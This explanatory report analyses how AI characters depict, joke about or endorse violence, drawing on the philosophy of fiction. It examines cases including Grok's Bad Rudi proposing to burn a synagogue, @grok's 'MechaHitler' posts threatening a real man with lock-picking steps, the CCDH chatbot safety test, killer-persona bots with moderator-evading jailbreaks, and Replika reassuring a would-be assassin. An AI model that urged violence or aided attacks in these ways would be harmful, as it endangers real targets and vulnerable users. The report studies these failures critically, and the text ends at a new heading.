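# Jokes, Fiction and the Endorsement of Violence by AI Characters

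## What separates depicting, joking about and endorsing violence

An AI character is a named persona that a language model plays in conversation. A language model is a program that has learned from large amounts of text how to continue the text it is given. The personas include cartoon animals, film villains, celebrities, tutors and romantic companions, and people use them for company, games, interactive stories and practical advice. Some of these characters joke about violence, others threaten it because the plot requires it, and a few have told users that real violence would be a good idea. The wording can be nearly identical in all three cases. They are harder to tell apart than they would be in a novel or a stand-up routine, partly because no single person wrote the line and can answer for it.

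### Who speaks when a character speaks

The company that develops the model first trains it, which determines what the model can do and which requests it tends to decline. A designer, who may work for a different company or be an amateur on a platform for home-made characters, then writes a system prompt. This text, which the model receives before the conversation starts, usually sets out the character's name, history, manner of speech and limits. The user then adds to the scene through their messages. For example, if the user writes "we are outside the town hall and you are holding a can of petrol", the model will normally carry on from there.

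None of the contributors to an AI character's dialogue is an author in the usual sense. A novelist chooses each sentence and knows its purpose. The developer has never seen the conversation, the designer has described the character's temperament but not written its lines, and the user writes half the dialogue and learns the rest by reading it. The model does produce the character's sentences, but philosophers and computer scientists disagree about whether a model has intentions of the kind an author has, and much of the theory of fiction depends on authors' intentions.

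Theatre is the closest older parallel to an AI playing a character. In *The Logical Status of Fictional Discourse*, the philosopher of language Searle (1975) likened the text of a play to a recipe, because the playwright gives directions and the pretending begins when actors follow them. A system prompt resembles such a recipe, with the model in the actor's place. But Galsworthy wrote the dialogue of *The Silver Box*, Searle's example, whereas a character designer leaves most of the dialogue to the model. The user's role is also different, roughly that of a spectator who joins the lead actor on stage, which does not ordinarily happen in a play.

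### Terms that come apart

Depiction means showing violence, or someone who favours it, without recommending it. Crime novels consist largely of depiction. A joke is a remark meant to amuse, which the speaker does not expect the listener to take at face value. Endorsement means presenting real violence as good, deserved or worth doing. This definition depends on what the words present to the listener, so a character can endorse an attack regardless of what happens inside the model. Incitement means urging an audience to commit violence. Each legal system defines it more narrowly. *Laughing on the edge* (Godioli, 2025) takes as a reference point the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which requires states to prohibit advocacy of national, racial or religious hatred that amounts to inciting discrimination, hostility or violence. Operational help is information that makes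 an attack easier to carry out, whether or not the speaker approves of the attack.

Endorsing violence, helping someone commit it and urging someone to commit it can each occur without the others. A pirate character who drinks to the murder of a living politician endorses violence but doesn't help anyone commit it. A chemistry-tutor character who condemns terrorism and then gives working instructions for a bomb helps without endorsing. Praising an assassination from two centuries ago endorses violence without urging anyone to act. A character who taunts an angry user with "you'd never have the nerve" may be urging violence without praising it.

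A joke, a story or a role can surround any of this speech and change how people read it. This report calls these surroundings "wrappers". Wrappers greatly affect whether speech endorses violence, since approval inside a story may not be anyone's approval outside it. They affect operational help much less, and Searle's account of fiction explains why.

### Pretending to assert

Searle started from a puzzle about *Little Red Riding Hood*. The word "red" must mean red in the story, or children could not follow it, but the storyteller is not responsible for whether anything red was there. Searle compared a *New York Times* report by Eileen Shanahan with the opening of a novel by Iris Murdoch. Shanahan wrote that a group of officials had rejected one of President Nixon's ideas. In doing so, she committed herself to the claim's truth, to having evidence for it and to believing it. (Searle adds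 a rule that an assertion should not already be obvious to both parties.) Murdoch wrote that a second lieutenant was pottering in a garden near Dublin in April 1916, and she took on none of those obligations.

On Searle's account, Murdoch was pretending to make an assertion. Searle distinguishes pretending in order to deceive, as when a man passes himself off as Nixon to get by the Secret Service, from pretending without deceit, as when a man plays Nixon at charades. Novelists pretend in the second sense. Conventions that writer and reader share suspend the ordinary obligations of speech without changing what the words mean. Searle worked this out for assertions, but it extends easily to proposals. Someone who says "let's burn down the town hall" while playing a villain is pretending to propose it.

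Whether a text is fiction depends on what its author intends, not on its wording, so the same sentence can be fiction or a sincere statement. This matters a great deal for AI characters, because readers cannot tell from a single line of a chat log whether it was part of a game.

Fiction also suspends only some of an author's commitments to the truth. Searle tests what an author is committed to by asking what would count as a mistake. If Sherlock Holmes and Watson travel from Baker Street to Paddington by an impossible route, Conan Doyle has made a mistake, but he made none by inventing Watson. Applied to violence, the test separates a villain's enthusiasm from a villain's instructions. If a villain correctly explains how to disable a particular make of alarm, the explanation works outside the story too, even though the villain's wish to get into the building is pretence.

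Searle counts most jokes as fiction, which he distinguishes from figures of speech. A clerk who sighs "I could burn this place down" at the end of a long day is exaggerating a sincere complaint. Searle would call this serious but non-literal speech, not fiction. Plenty of violent talk by people and AI characters is of this kind.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fiction* (2019) gives the standard objection that pretence is neither necessary nor sufficient for fiction. It is not necessary because works of fiction contain sentences their authors meant; Searle himself took the first line of *Anna Karenina*, on happy and unhappy families, to be a genuine assertion. The second half of the objection, which the encyclopedia draws from Gregory Currie, matters more here. Pretence is not sufficient because people also pretend to assert when they mimic someone or speak ironically. A columnist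 who writes "another triumph for the fire brigade" after a botched rescue is pretending to praise the brigade while accusing it. So showing that a speaker was "only pretending", the usual defence of a violent joke, does not establish that the speaker meant nothing.

Searle's reliance on the author's intentions raises a separate problem for AI characters, because it is unclear whose intentions count. Kendall Walton's rival account, also described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, focuses on the audience. For Walton, a text is fiction if its function is to serve as a prop in a game of make-believe, so that readers are supposed to imagine what it describes. Children who agree that tree stumps are bears use the stumps as props, even though stumps have no intentions. That makes the theory a better fit for chatbots, since a cartoon goose on an entertainment app can be a prop whatever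 one thinks about the mind of the model behind it. The uncertainty is then about whether the user is still playing. Walton lets several things settle a prop's function, including its maker's intentions and people's views about its proper use, so one reader's confusion does not stop a story from being fiction. In a private chat, though, there may be only one reader, and if that person no longer treats the exchange as make-believe, no game is going on.

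### Using words and mentioning them

A speaker who repeats violent words to report or condemn them can appeal to a different distinction, between using a word and mentioning it. Using a word means talking about the world with it, while mentioning it means talking about the word itself or about someone having said it. *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) gives the example that bananas have a peel, which uses the word, and that "bananas" has seven letters, which mentions it. The paper studies counterspeech, meaning replies that oppose hateful or false posts. If someone writes that Jews are born greedy, they use the stereotype, and a person who replies that the charge goes back to medieval prejudice and has nothing to do with how Jews handle money mentions it. The reply has to repeat some of the offending language to oppose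 it. Across the paper's 1,826 pairs of posts and replies, the longest run of text the two shared averaged about three and a half words. The paper also notes that informal writing online often lacks the quotation marks or italics that would signal a mention.

By this standard, a newsreader character who reports what an arsonist shouted has only mentioned the call to arson. A villain's lines are harder to classify because AI characters usually speak in the first person. Without a narrator to add "he cried", the lines look like plain use. Searle discussed the same situation in the Holmes stories, where Conan Doyle pretends to be Watson making assertions. "Pretended use" seems to describe a villain's line better than "use" or "mention".

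Mentioning words rather than asserting them also guarantees less than it appears to. A speaker can quote a murderer's slogan with relish, and a set of instructions works just as well when it is quoted with disapproval.

Lepoutre, whose argument Godioli summarises, raises a deeper objection. Repeating hateful content in order to reject it, which Lepoutre calls negative counterspeech, may strengthen that content's hold by keeping it in view. Positive counterspeech avoids this risk by presenting a different picture instead. Lepoutre's objection is about effects on an audience, whereas the distinction between use and mention is about what speakers are doing with the words, so the distinction can be sound even if he is right. But if he is right, mentioning hateful words with a harmless intention can still do harm, as might happen when a character keeps reciting an extremist's lines to mock them.

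### How a story can convey a claim about the real world

An audience that knows a story is fiction may still come away believing something about the real world. Searle thought that almost any important work of fiction conveys serious messages that are not in the text, and he admitted that there was no general theory of how it does so. García-Carpintero (2019), in *Assertions in Fictions*, proposes that works of fiction make real assertions indirectly, by a mechanism that includes the ordinary way speakers imply more than they say.

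*Scorekeeping in a pornographic language game* (West and Langton, 1999) offers a more specific mechanism, in this case for how pornography changes people. It describes two existing answers, that pornography persuades its consumers as political speech does and that it conditions them psychologically, and proposes another based on presupposition. Lewis had observed in *Scorekeeping in a Language Game* that the parties to any conversation take certain things for granted, and that some remarks are acceptable only if the right things are taken for granted. When they are not, listeners tend to start assuming them, an adjustment Lewis called accommodation. Heck's *Pornography and Accommodation* gives the example of a speaker who wonders aloud whether Jean regrets voting for Smith. Nobody has said that Jean voted for Smith, but a listener who did not know this can learn it from the remark.

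Audiences also use accommodation to follow stories. According to West and Langton, some pornographic stories make little sense unless the viewer assumes that women enjoy rape. He then carries that assumption into encounters with real women and no longer hears their refusals as refusals. West and Langton add that fiction normally mixes invention with fact, and that readers do learn facts from it, such as how the streets of London are laid out. They call authors who don't let readers tell the invention from the factual background "background blurrers", and the audiences of such authors may learn things that are false. Comic violence could mislead people in the same way. A running gag about a character who sets fire to tax offices may depend on the idea that tax officials are thieves who deserve it, even if no line in the gag says so.

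Heck grants much of this for the sake of argument but disputes the inference from what viewers accept during a story to what they believe afterwards. Accommodating an assumption means accepting it for the purposes of the current conversation, which doesn't require believing it. If one friend says "suppose Alex is a spy", another can reply that Sam must be a spy too without either of them believing that Alex is one. Similarly, a reader who finds an article suggesting that Michelle Obama was "also" born in Africa can recognize the false assumption that her husband was born there, accept it while following the article, and drop it at the end. A film's viewers can do the same, so accommodation alone cannot explain a lasting change of mind.

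Heck suggests that pornography can influence viewers, but that its influence depends on whether they trust it. Some viewers, including adolescents with few honest sources of information, treat what they see as a reliable guide to what sex is like, and so they learn bad lessons from it.

The objection seems right about the mechanism, and it changes which AI characters one would expect to cause trouble. A cackling villain has little credibility about what tax officials deserve. A companion character that a user consults every evening about money, work and family quarrels may have a lot, and its violent asides come in the middle of advice the user acts on. A difference between chat and film also bears on Heck's argument. A viewer can silently reject a film's assumptions without social consequences, whereas a user has to interrupt the scene to challenge a character's assumption. Experiments are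 needed to find out how much this affects what users end up believing.

### What a dark joke is aimed at

Interpreting a joke also requires working out who or what the listener is supposed to laugh at. Godioli, who studies how judges interpret humour, defines dark humour as a comic clash between two frames of reference, at least one of which people associate with intense sadness, grief or horror. The grim frame has victims and a taboo against laughing, and it often also has wrongdoers and people who helped them or stood by. Godioli distinguishes three types of dark humour by which of these elements the joke appears to exploit.

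Disparaging dark humour mocks the victims. Racist jokes that make light of racial violence are an example, and they overlap with derogatory humour, which demeans a person or group whether or not the subject is grim. Sarcastic dark humour ridicules the wrongdoers. Taboo-breaking dark humour plays with the taboo itself, sometimes as a way of coping (Godioli cites research on prisoners of war and firefighters) and sometimes for the thrill of saying something forbidden.

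Jonathan Swift's *A Modest Proposal* (1729), the classic sarcastic case, recommends selling the children of the Irish poor as food. Its narrator approves of the scheme without reservation and discusses whether a child is best stewed, roasted, baked or boiled. Swift was imitating the reasoning of English colonial rule and taking it to an extreme so that readers would turn their disgust on the rulers. Anyone who measured endorsement by counting approving sentences would miss the sarcasm and classify the pamphlet as a clear endorsement of killing.

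Godioli says the types can overlap and depend on interpretation, because they describe a joke's perceived aim, and listeners with different assumptions perceive different aims. Disaster jokes can demean the dead, satirise the news coverage and help people cope at the same time. Speakers exploit this ambiguity: extremists often present hateful material as mere taboo-breaking, and people can avoid blame by claiming afterwards that they were being sarcastic. How well the sarcastic type works also depends on its distance from real life. Godioli observes that Swift's English readers were never likely to become cannibals, while a Russian comedian's parody about hunting gay men, which later reached the courts, was uncomfortably close to violence that does occur.

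### One line in four settings

Suppose a cartoon goose on a chat app says "let's burn down the town hall" in four different settings. In the first, the goose is the villain of an adventure it and the user are making up together, and it is speaking to its henchmen. In the second, it is joking about an invented town called Puddlewick, where the town-hall clock runs four minutes slow, and it proposes fire as the only fair remedy. In the third, the user has spent an hour complaining about a planning decision, named the real building where the officials work, and said the officials should be punished for it. In the fourth, the user mentions a news report of an arson attack on a real town hall, and the goose cheers the arsonist and adds the line as a toast.

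The words are the same in each case, so the difference must come from the setting. One way to find it is to apply Searle's test about mistakes and ask whether anything would have gone wrong if the town hall turned out not to exist. Nothing would have in the villain's adventure or in Puddlewick. With the grudge and the news report, the remark is about an actual building with people in it, so it matters whether the target is real.

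Another question is whether the character is speaking to the user as someone who might act. When the character says "let's" in the adventure, the word includes the henchmen, and the user only as a player. In the conversation about the grudge, it includes the user as a person with a grievance, an address and perhaps a car.

Godioli's typology is a reason to look at what the speaker mocks. The Puddlewick joke mocks the goose's lack of proportion. If a toast to a real arsonist includes a joke about the clerks running for the exits, that joke mocks the victims.

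Finally, one can restate the remark without the joke or story. The Puddlewick remark becomes the claim that a slow clock justifies arson, which nobody is proposing. The toast is still praise for the man who set fire to the building, and the goose's voice only made that approval sound lighter. This also gives the right answer for Swift, because *A Modest Proposal* without its irony is an indictment of English rule.

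| Setting | Is the target real? | Is the user addressed as someone who might act? | What is mocked? | Does approval survive without the wrapper? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Villain in an adventure | No | No, only as a player | Possibly the villain | No |
| Slow clock in Puddlewick | No | No | The goose's reasoning | No |
| User with a grudge | Yes | Yes | Nothing obvious | Yes |
| Toast to a real arsonist | Yes | Not necessarily | Often the victims | Yes |

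In the terms defined earlier, the villain's line is depiction, the Puddlewick line is a joke, and the toast is endorsement. The line to the aggrieved user is incitement in the everyday sense, whether or not a court would call it that. None of the four contains operational help. If the villain went on to describe accurately how to defeat the sprinklers in a common type of public building, the scene would contain operational help, but every answer in the first row would stay the same. Operational help therefore has to be checked separately, by asking whether the information would work for someone outside the story.

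Real conversations are less clear-cut than the table. A user angry at the council might take the goose's line to mean making a scene at the next public meeting, and that is the more likely reading if the conversation so far has been about petitions and placards. Without the joke, the line still expresses approval, but of a protest. The context can also change partway through, as when a user playing the villain's adventure says that the town hall is the one on their own high street and that the clerk who turned them down works on the second floor. The goose may then repeat its earlier line word for word, in the same silly voice, but it will be speaking to someone with a real target.

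## Cases in which deployed characters urged violence

Chatbots that anyone could download have produced lines much like the goose's. In one case, a company had written the character to be as offensive as possible. In others, users built the character, or a persona appeared under instructions that described no character. How a character originated affects who could have foreseen the violent lines and who could have stopped them.

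### Bad Rudi, a character written to shock

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, makes a chatbot called Grok, which people can use through an app, through a website or by tagging the @grok account on Musk's social network X. On 14 July 2025 the company added animated companions to the app, according to TechDevNotes' *Rudi*, a fan reference page. One of them is a red panda with two personalities. Good Rudi tells children's stories. Bad Rudi, which the press and xAI's own files also spell "Bad Rudy", has the same body but swears, insults the user and proposes outrages.

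The panda's system prompt became public when cyoungberg, a user of the code-sharing site GitHub, posted a configuration taken from the app under the title *Grok Companion Extracted Params*. The file looks genuine because its instructions for Ani, the flirtatious companion that xAI released at the same time, contain phrases that MediaPost's *xAI's Chatbot 'Companions' Raise Safety, Moderation Concerns* attributed to xAI in the week of the launch. In August 2025, 404 Media's *Grok Exposes Underlying Prompts for Its AI Personas* reported that Grok's website was exposing the prompts for several other personas, including a conspiracy theorist that xAI had told to believe sincerely in its own theories.

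Bad Rudi's prompt describes a troll who wants a reaction and has "the moral compass of a crack-addled sewer rat". It contains nothing about sincere belief. The panda's goal is to cause chaos and be "utterly hilarious in your horribleness", and violence is part of the comedy throughout. The panda may play the victim and then threaten someone with a lit M-80, a large firecracker, and one sample scheme is to tamper with a baby's formula. xAI also capped each reply at roughly 18 to 25 words, which leaves room for an outrageous proposal but very little for the absurd reasoning that made the Puddlewick line recognisable as a joke.

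The prompt makes the panda an "equal-opportunity offender" and does not distinguish invented targets from real ones. But it refers to further "extended" instructions that are not in the file, so xAI may have set limits there.

If the panda character from Musk's AI company had safeguards, they were weak. In a test described by MediaPost, TechCrunch reporter Amanda Silberling told the panda, "We should go to a synagogue." It agreed, proposed to "light it up" and dance in the flames, and added that it would moon the rabbi. Another reply was about bombing a technology conference, on the grounds that chaos has no favourites. NBC News got milder replies in its tests, which are summarised in The Independent's *Musk's AI company testing two 'companions'*. The panda suggested overthrowing the Pope and stealing a yacht in California. The yacht may well have come from the character's prompt, which mocks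 the poor for not stealing one. The idea of burning a synagogue did not come from the prompt, and Silberling had only suggested going to one.

The synagogue line could be called a joke because Silberling had named no particular building and expressed no grievance, and a farting cartoon panda is hard to mistake for an adviser. But the panda proposed humiliating the rabbi, and people do attack synagogues. A character that proposes burning places of worship lacks the distance from real life that protected Swift's satire. Silberling also got the line without a trick, using only a bland opening sentence.

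To meet Bad Rudi, users had to switch on companions in the app's settings and then choose the vulgar panda over the family-friendly default. Musk called this a soft launch and said he would make the characters easier to activate, The Independent reported. MediaPost described companions as a feature for subscribers, but Tom's Guide's *I tried Grok's new companion feature* found them free on the iPhone app. The two-step opt-in counts in xAI's favour, since someone who picks the "bad" panda presumably understands that it is an act. However, it did not establish the user's age, and MediaPost noted that the App Store made Grok available to anyone over 11.

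The extracted file also suggests that xAI made Bad Rudi by copying the children's storyteller and replacing the system prompt. Both versions have the same list of greetings, such as "Snuggle in, Rudy's got a tale to tell!", and the same instructions to draw backgrounds in the style of a children's book. A setting in the file appears to turn the greetings off, so users may never have heard them from the obscene version.

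xAI later separated them by age, at least on paper. Testers for Common Sense Media's *Grok and @grok on X* (2026), who worked from November 2025 to January 2026, found that the app offered only Good Rudi to users who gave an age under 18. Adult accounts had both pandas. But the app accepted whatever age a user typed, the website did not ask, and the App Store rating was 13+. Good Rudi itself was not reliable either: in long conversations it began to answer in the adult companions' voices, with sexual content.

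xAI kept Bad Rudi and even gave it a telephone number. TechDevNotes describes a panda that is still profane but also a loyal "best bro" who cares about the user, a trait missing from the extracted prompt, so the company may have softened the character. Outsiders have trouble checking. The public GitHub repository of SpaceXAI, as the company now calls itself there, carries the description "Prompts for our Grok chat assistant" and the @grok account, with no mention of companions.

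### MechaHitler, a character nobody had chosen

Six days before Rudi's launch, the @grok account on X started calling itself "MechaHitler", though no one had selected a comic villain persona for it. NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) traced the name to a character in the video game *Wolfenstein*.

Grok later described its use of the name as "pure satire", but satire needs a target, and it is hard to identify one here. In another thread, the account claimed to have identified a woman in a video, accused her of celebrating the deaths of white children in the 2025 Texas floods, and remarked of the surname Steinberg, "Every damn time, as they say." NPR found what seemed to be the same video posted online in 2021, and the X account that Grok tagged appeared to have nothing to do with the woman. Despite its joking tone, the post made a false accusation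 and followed it with a slur against Jews.

The most violent posts concerned Will Stancil, a lawyer and political commentator who had run for the Minnesota House of Representatives. The account wrote graphic fantasies of raping him and step-by-step instructions for picking the lock on his front door, according to The Minnesota Star Tribune's *Minnesota political analyst Will Stancil faces disturbing threats from X chatbot Grok* (2025). Weeks earlier, a gunman had killed one Minnesota lawmaker and badly wounded another. The newspaper's text in the AI Incident Database says the posts answered prompts from hundreds of users, and The Independent reported that users turned on Stancil after he drew attention to an earlier Grok post that appeared to endorse rape. Some of the scenes cast Musk as the attacker. Readers would hardly have taken these scenes for fact, but the posts were public and described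 a real man with a real address. Saeedy (2025), in *Why xAI's Grok Went Rogue*, put the potential audience in the millions.

After giving the instructions, Grok ended one of the break-in posts with a disclaimer that "this is fantasy" and that burglary is a felony, according to IBTimes UK's *'Bring Lockpicks and Lube'* (2025). The disclaimer arguably withdrew any endorsement of the burglary, but a reader who wanted the instructions still had them.

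Early reports linked the posts to a change that xAI had made to Grok's public instructions over the 4 July weekend, which Czopek (2025) described for the fact-checking site PolitiFact. In the new text, xAI instructed the chatbot not to shy away from "politically incorrect" claims as long as they were well substantiated. xAI deleted the text on Tuesday 8 July, the day of the worst posts, according to NPR.

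Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reported that the company apologized at the end of that week and gave a different explanation. According to xAI, a change to code that feeds into Grok had brought old instructions back into use at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, and they stayed live for 16 hours. xAI said it had run "ablations", removing parts of a system to see what changes, and had found three lines responsible. The first told Grok to tell it like it is and not to fear offending politically correct people. The second told it to understand a post's tone, context and language and reflect them in the reply, and the third to answer like a human and keep things engaging.

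xAI said that the instruction to be engaging sometimes overrode the chatbot's values, and that the instruction to match the thread's tone made it continue whatever was already there, including hate speech, when it should have refused. This is plausible, because matching the tone of a thread in which dozens of people are daring a chatbot to threaten someone could lead it to make threats. It also fits Musk's comment that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts". But compliance cannot fully explain the behavior, because Engadget reported that in some cases the Nazi references appeared without any prompting.

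Outsiders could not easily test xAI's explanation. The programmer Simon Willison, who reproduced the company's statement in Willison (2025), later pointed out that the line about offending people was missing from the company's published prompt history. He recommended that xAI update its repository automatically whenever it changed a prompt. Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, told NPR that models do not "precisely understand" their system prompts and are still predicting the next word, after training on unfiltered text from the internet. If Hall is right, the three lines may have triggered the behaviour, but the material itself came from the training data.

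The system prompt lines blamed for the @grok posts look mild beside those for Bad Rudi, the panda. They contain no obscenity or violence and don't assign a character. Yet the @grok posts were worse than anything reporters got from Bad Rudi, because they named a living person and explained how to get into his house. The comparison is rough, since hundreds of hostile users were pushing @grok in public while only a handful of journalists tried Bad Rudi. It still suggests that a reviewer who looked only for shocking language in system prompts would have stopped Bad Rudi's and missed the one that led to worse posts.

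xAI paused Grok's replies on the evening of 8 July, removed the old code, apologised and published the new system prompt. Deletion was slower. The Independent found posts about Stancil still online on Wednesday morning, and Stancil talked publicly about suing. Six months later, Common Sense Media still found that the @grok account worked under looser content rules than the app and tolerated more abuse, and that Grok tended to answer ambiguous prompts with something "edgy" even in the mode meant for children.

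### Role-play platforms and the CCDH test

Bad Rudi and MechaHitler became known through what reporters and users happened to try. CNN and the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, tested chatbots more systematically, putting the same set of situations to ten of them in November and December 2025. Eight were general assistants: ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Copilot, Meta AI, DeepSeek, Perplexity and Snapchat's My AI. The other two, Character.AI and Replika, are services on which people talk to characters. IBTimes UK's *AI Chatbots Fail Safety Tests* (2026) gives 11 March 2026 as the date the findings were published.

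Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds* and IBTimes UK report that the testers posed as 13-year-old boys, one in the United States and one in Ireland. Their 18 scenarios included school shootings, bombings of religious buildings and assassinations. According to Android Authority, each conversation started with signs of mental distress and moved towards questions about targets, tactics and weapons. The exercise produced 720 responses, an average of 72 per chatbot.

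CCDH recorded separately whether a chatbot assisted the boy, encouraged him, or tried to talk him out of violence. A chatbot assisted if it supplied information that would help with the attack he seemed to be planning, whatever attitude it took. It encouraged violence if it urged him to go ahead. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, reports that Perplexity assisted in 100 percent of its responses and Meta AI in 97 percent, while Claude discouraged the user in 76 percent.

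These categories match the distinction between operational help and endorsement, and the examples show why both are necessary. Copilot said it needed to be careful, then gave detailed advice about rifles. ChatGPT gave maps of a high-school campus to a user interested in school violence. Neither chatbot expressed approval of violence. Android Authority reports that DeepSeek, in a conversation about possible violence against a politician, ended its advice on choosing a rifle with "Happy (and safe) shooting!" The phrase sounds like encouragement, but it is more likely a polite sign-off, like one a shop assistant might give a hunter, that didn't take into account who the user was.

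By contrast, CCDH counted seven cases in which Character.AI encouraged violence. In one, it suggested that the user physically assault a politician, and IBTimes UK reported that it did so without prompting. The character was Gojo Satoru, according to Gizmodo, a sorcerer from the manga *Jujutsu Kaisen*. Fights make up much of the manga's plot, so recommending a beating may have been in character. But the tester was posing as a distressed teenage boy talking about a politician, not as a fellow sorcerer, which makes the case similar to that of the user with a grudge against the town hall.

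OpenAI objected that the study's method was flawed, and Gizmodo called the findings eye-opening but limited in scope and statistical rigour. The objection to the method has some merit for the assistance figures, because a map of a school or advice about a hunting rifle is harmless in most conversations. Judging those answers depends on whether a chatbot should have connected the question with what the boy had said a few messages earlier. CCDH says it plainly should, and that Claude's results show a chatbot can. A skilled librarian who had heard the whole conversation would probably agree. To learn how often this vigilance would lead chatbots to refuse harmless questions, though, one would have to put the same questions to the same chatbots without the warning signs and count the refusals.

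The complaint is much weaker against the finding on encouragement. A school map has innocent uses, but a suggestion to assault a politician is innocent only if both sides took it as make-believe. That is harder to accept here because the testers had written the user as someone in trouble.

The seven cases cannot be used to estimate a rate for Character.AI as a whole. If they came from 72 responses, they make up about 10 percent, and sampling error alone would be compatible with a rate between about 5 and 19 percent. The true uncertainty is larger, since messages within one conversation influence each other. The cases also came from a single character on a platform where users have made an enormous number, and a gentler character might have responded differently. The test also does not separate the persona's contribution from the model's. To do that, the researchers would have had to run the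 same model on the same scenarios without a character.

### Bots of real killers

Gojo Satoru is fictional, but users of role-play platforms have also made characters based on real murderers. GNET, a research network on extremism and technology, reports that thousands of people have chatted with these characters. It found bots of the serial killers John Wayne Gacy, Jeffrey Dahmer and Rodney Alcala on Character.AI, and it also describes bots of school shooters. The people who make these bots typically belong to what researchers call dark fandoms, online communities that admire or obsess over killers.

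Users create these characters by supplying a name, a picture and a description, and the platform's model generates their dialogue. Moderators therefore have to find harmful bots after people have made them, and some makers work hard to avoid detection. Graphika, a firm that analyses online networks, searched five character platforms for harmful bots active at the end of January 2025. It found communities that ran competitions for new characters, took commissions and polled users for ideas. They used alternative spellings, kept catalogues on other sites and wrote jailbreaks into the characters to get past moderators.

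Character.AI promised sweeping safety changes after lawsuits and press reports, and in October 2025 it moved to limit long chats by minors. In March 2026, Futurism still found romanticised versions of mass murderers freely available on the platform. The company did not immediately answer when Futurism asked why.

The existence of a Dahmer bot does not show how it talks about the murders. It might boast about them, express remorse or answer a true-crime fan's questions about the trial. Playing a real killer is depiction, as it is when an actor does it in a film. But a boastful reply risks expressing approval of real killings, whose victims have living families, and a bot that invites the user to admire those killings is doing what the goose did when it toasted the arsonist. GNET itself warns against overstating the link with real violence. It regards radicalisation in one-to-one chats as rare,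 though perhaps a likelier near-term problem than chatbots that terrorists build as recruiters.

### Sarai, a companion that agreed

The best-documented case in which a character's words preceded an attempted attack is that of Jaswant Singh Chail, and it involved neither a joke nor a villain. On Christmas morning 2021, a police officer met Chail, then 19, in the private grounds of Windsor Castle. He was wearing a metal mask and carrying a loaded crossbow, and he said he was there to kill the Queen. *Sentencing Remarks of Mr Justice Hilliard* (Hilliard, 2023) sets out Chail's conversations with an AI companion in some detail, along with the evidence of three psychiatrists.

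Chail had joined Replika, an app for creating artificial companions, on 2 December and named his companion Sarai. Hilliard does not suggest that he gave it a violent personality. A week later, Sarai proposed role play, perhaps romantic. Chail and the chatbot exchanged thousands of sexually explicit messages, according to BreakingNews.ie. The New Daily (2023) reported that he told no one but Sarai about his plan, though he wrote in his journal that he had also told a horse in a field the day before.

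On 5 December Chail told Sarai he was an assassin and asked whether it still loved him. On the 11th he said he would probably die achieving his purpose. Sarai replied that it wanted to prevent that and that his purpose was to live. Two days later he asked whether he was mad, delusional or insecure, and Sarai said it did not think so. On the 17th he wrote that he believed his purpose was to assassinate the Queen. On the 22nd he asked whether he could go after his target sooner than planned, and Sarai reassured him that this would be all right. On Christmas Eve he said he would die the next day. Sarai told him it would never let that happen, but agreed that they would be united in death.

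Sarai never proposed killing anyone in the exchanges that Hilliard describes. Its reassurance on the 22nd came closest to urging violence, and Chail had supplied both the idea and the question. Even setting the romance aside, Sarai was telling a man who had announced an assassination that he could carry it out sooner.

Chail may not have treated the conversation as fiction. On 18 December he asked how much of Sarai's love was a lie, and it answered that it was "a robot through and through". The next day it told him their love was real. He called himself Darth Chailus, after the Sith, the villains of *Star Wars*. Hilliard concluded that by Christmas he was psychotic and believed either that he was turning into this character or that it was emerging from him. He also believed that he was talking to an angel through the app. By then, he may not have been playing what Walton calls a game of make-believe.

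The remarks establish that Chail made his plan before he started talking to the chatbot. He told a psychiatrist that he had become angry about the 1919 Amritsar massacre, in which British troops killed hundreds of Indians, during a visit in 2018, and that he formed the plan early in 2021. He then applied to the Ministry of Defence Police and the Grenadier Guards, partly to get near the royal family. In September he searched the internet for "Sandringham Christmas", and he bought the crossbow on 9 November, more than three weeks before he started talking to Sarai. Hilliard also found that Chail had the idea of killing the Queen before he became mentally ill.

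Whether Sarai strengthened an existing plan is less clear. Two of the psychiatrists thought it might have. Dr Brown, who treated Chail at Broadmoor, a high-security psychiatric hospital, diagnosed psychosis and thought that a lonely, suicidal young man would have been especially vulnerable to the encouragement the chatbot appeared to give. Brown also recorded that being united with Sarai after death was "quite a big motivating factor" for Chail. Professor Blackwood, whom the prosecution instructed, found no psychosis and thought Chail knew he was talking to software, but also thought the chatbot's supportive programming "may have served to bolster and reinforce" his intentions.

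But in this evidence, the name Sarai refers to both the app's character and a figure Chail saw. Since childhood he had experienced four figures, three male and one female, whom he described as angels, and he came to believe that the female figure and the app were the same person. Only the app produced messages that a court could read. Chail was still seeing the female figure in Broadmoor in February 2022. He told Brown that the angels had encouraged him but had never told him to assassinate the Queen, and nobody could say how much of that encouragement had appeared in the app's messages.

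There is also evidence that Sarai influenced Chail against violence. He told the police in February 2022 that he had given up in the castle grounds because he remembered Sarai saying that his purpose was to live. Hilliard accepted this, writing that Chail remembered what Sarai had said "and so he abandoned his plan". But Chail gave this account afterwards, while facing serious charges, and he had just met an armed officer when he gave up. If the account is true, the same character that reassured him about the date also helped to stop him.

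Hilliard did not need to decide how much the chatbot contributed, and he made no finding on it. He sentenced Chail to nine years in custody, to begin in hospital, with a further five years on licence. He explained reductions for mental disorder, the guilty plea, youth, remorse, the lack of previous convictions and the overlap between the three offences, but mentioned none for the chatbot's encouragement. Replika's maker was not on trial. Hilliard does not describe the app breaking off the conversation or alerting anyone.

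Researchers have since tried to study this kind of agreement outside criminal cases. ISD's *Radicalisation in closed loops* (2026) examined how general and companion chatbots handled antisemitism, misogyny and hatred of migrants. It divided radicalisation into priming a user with extremist ideas, reinforcing ideas the user already has, and escalating towards action. If Brown and Blackwood are right, Sarai belongs mainly under reinforcement. ISD also asked whether a chatbot's replies start, interrupt, sustain or intensify a harmful conversation. Sarai interrupted such a conversation on 11 December, when it told Chail that his purpose was to live, but by 22 December it was sustaining one.

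## How playing a role changes what a model will say

Sarai's reassurance to Chail and Bad Rudi's line about the synagogue both came from software playing a character. A model assigned a character can also answer requests it would decline as an ordinary assistant, and researchers have begun to trace how this happens inside the model.

### Continuing the text as someone else

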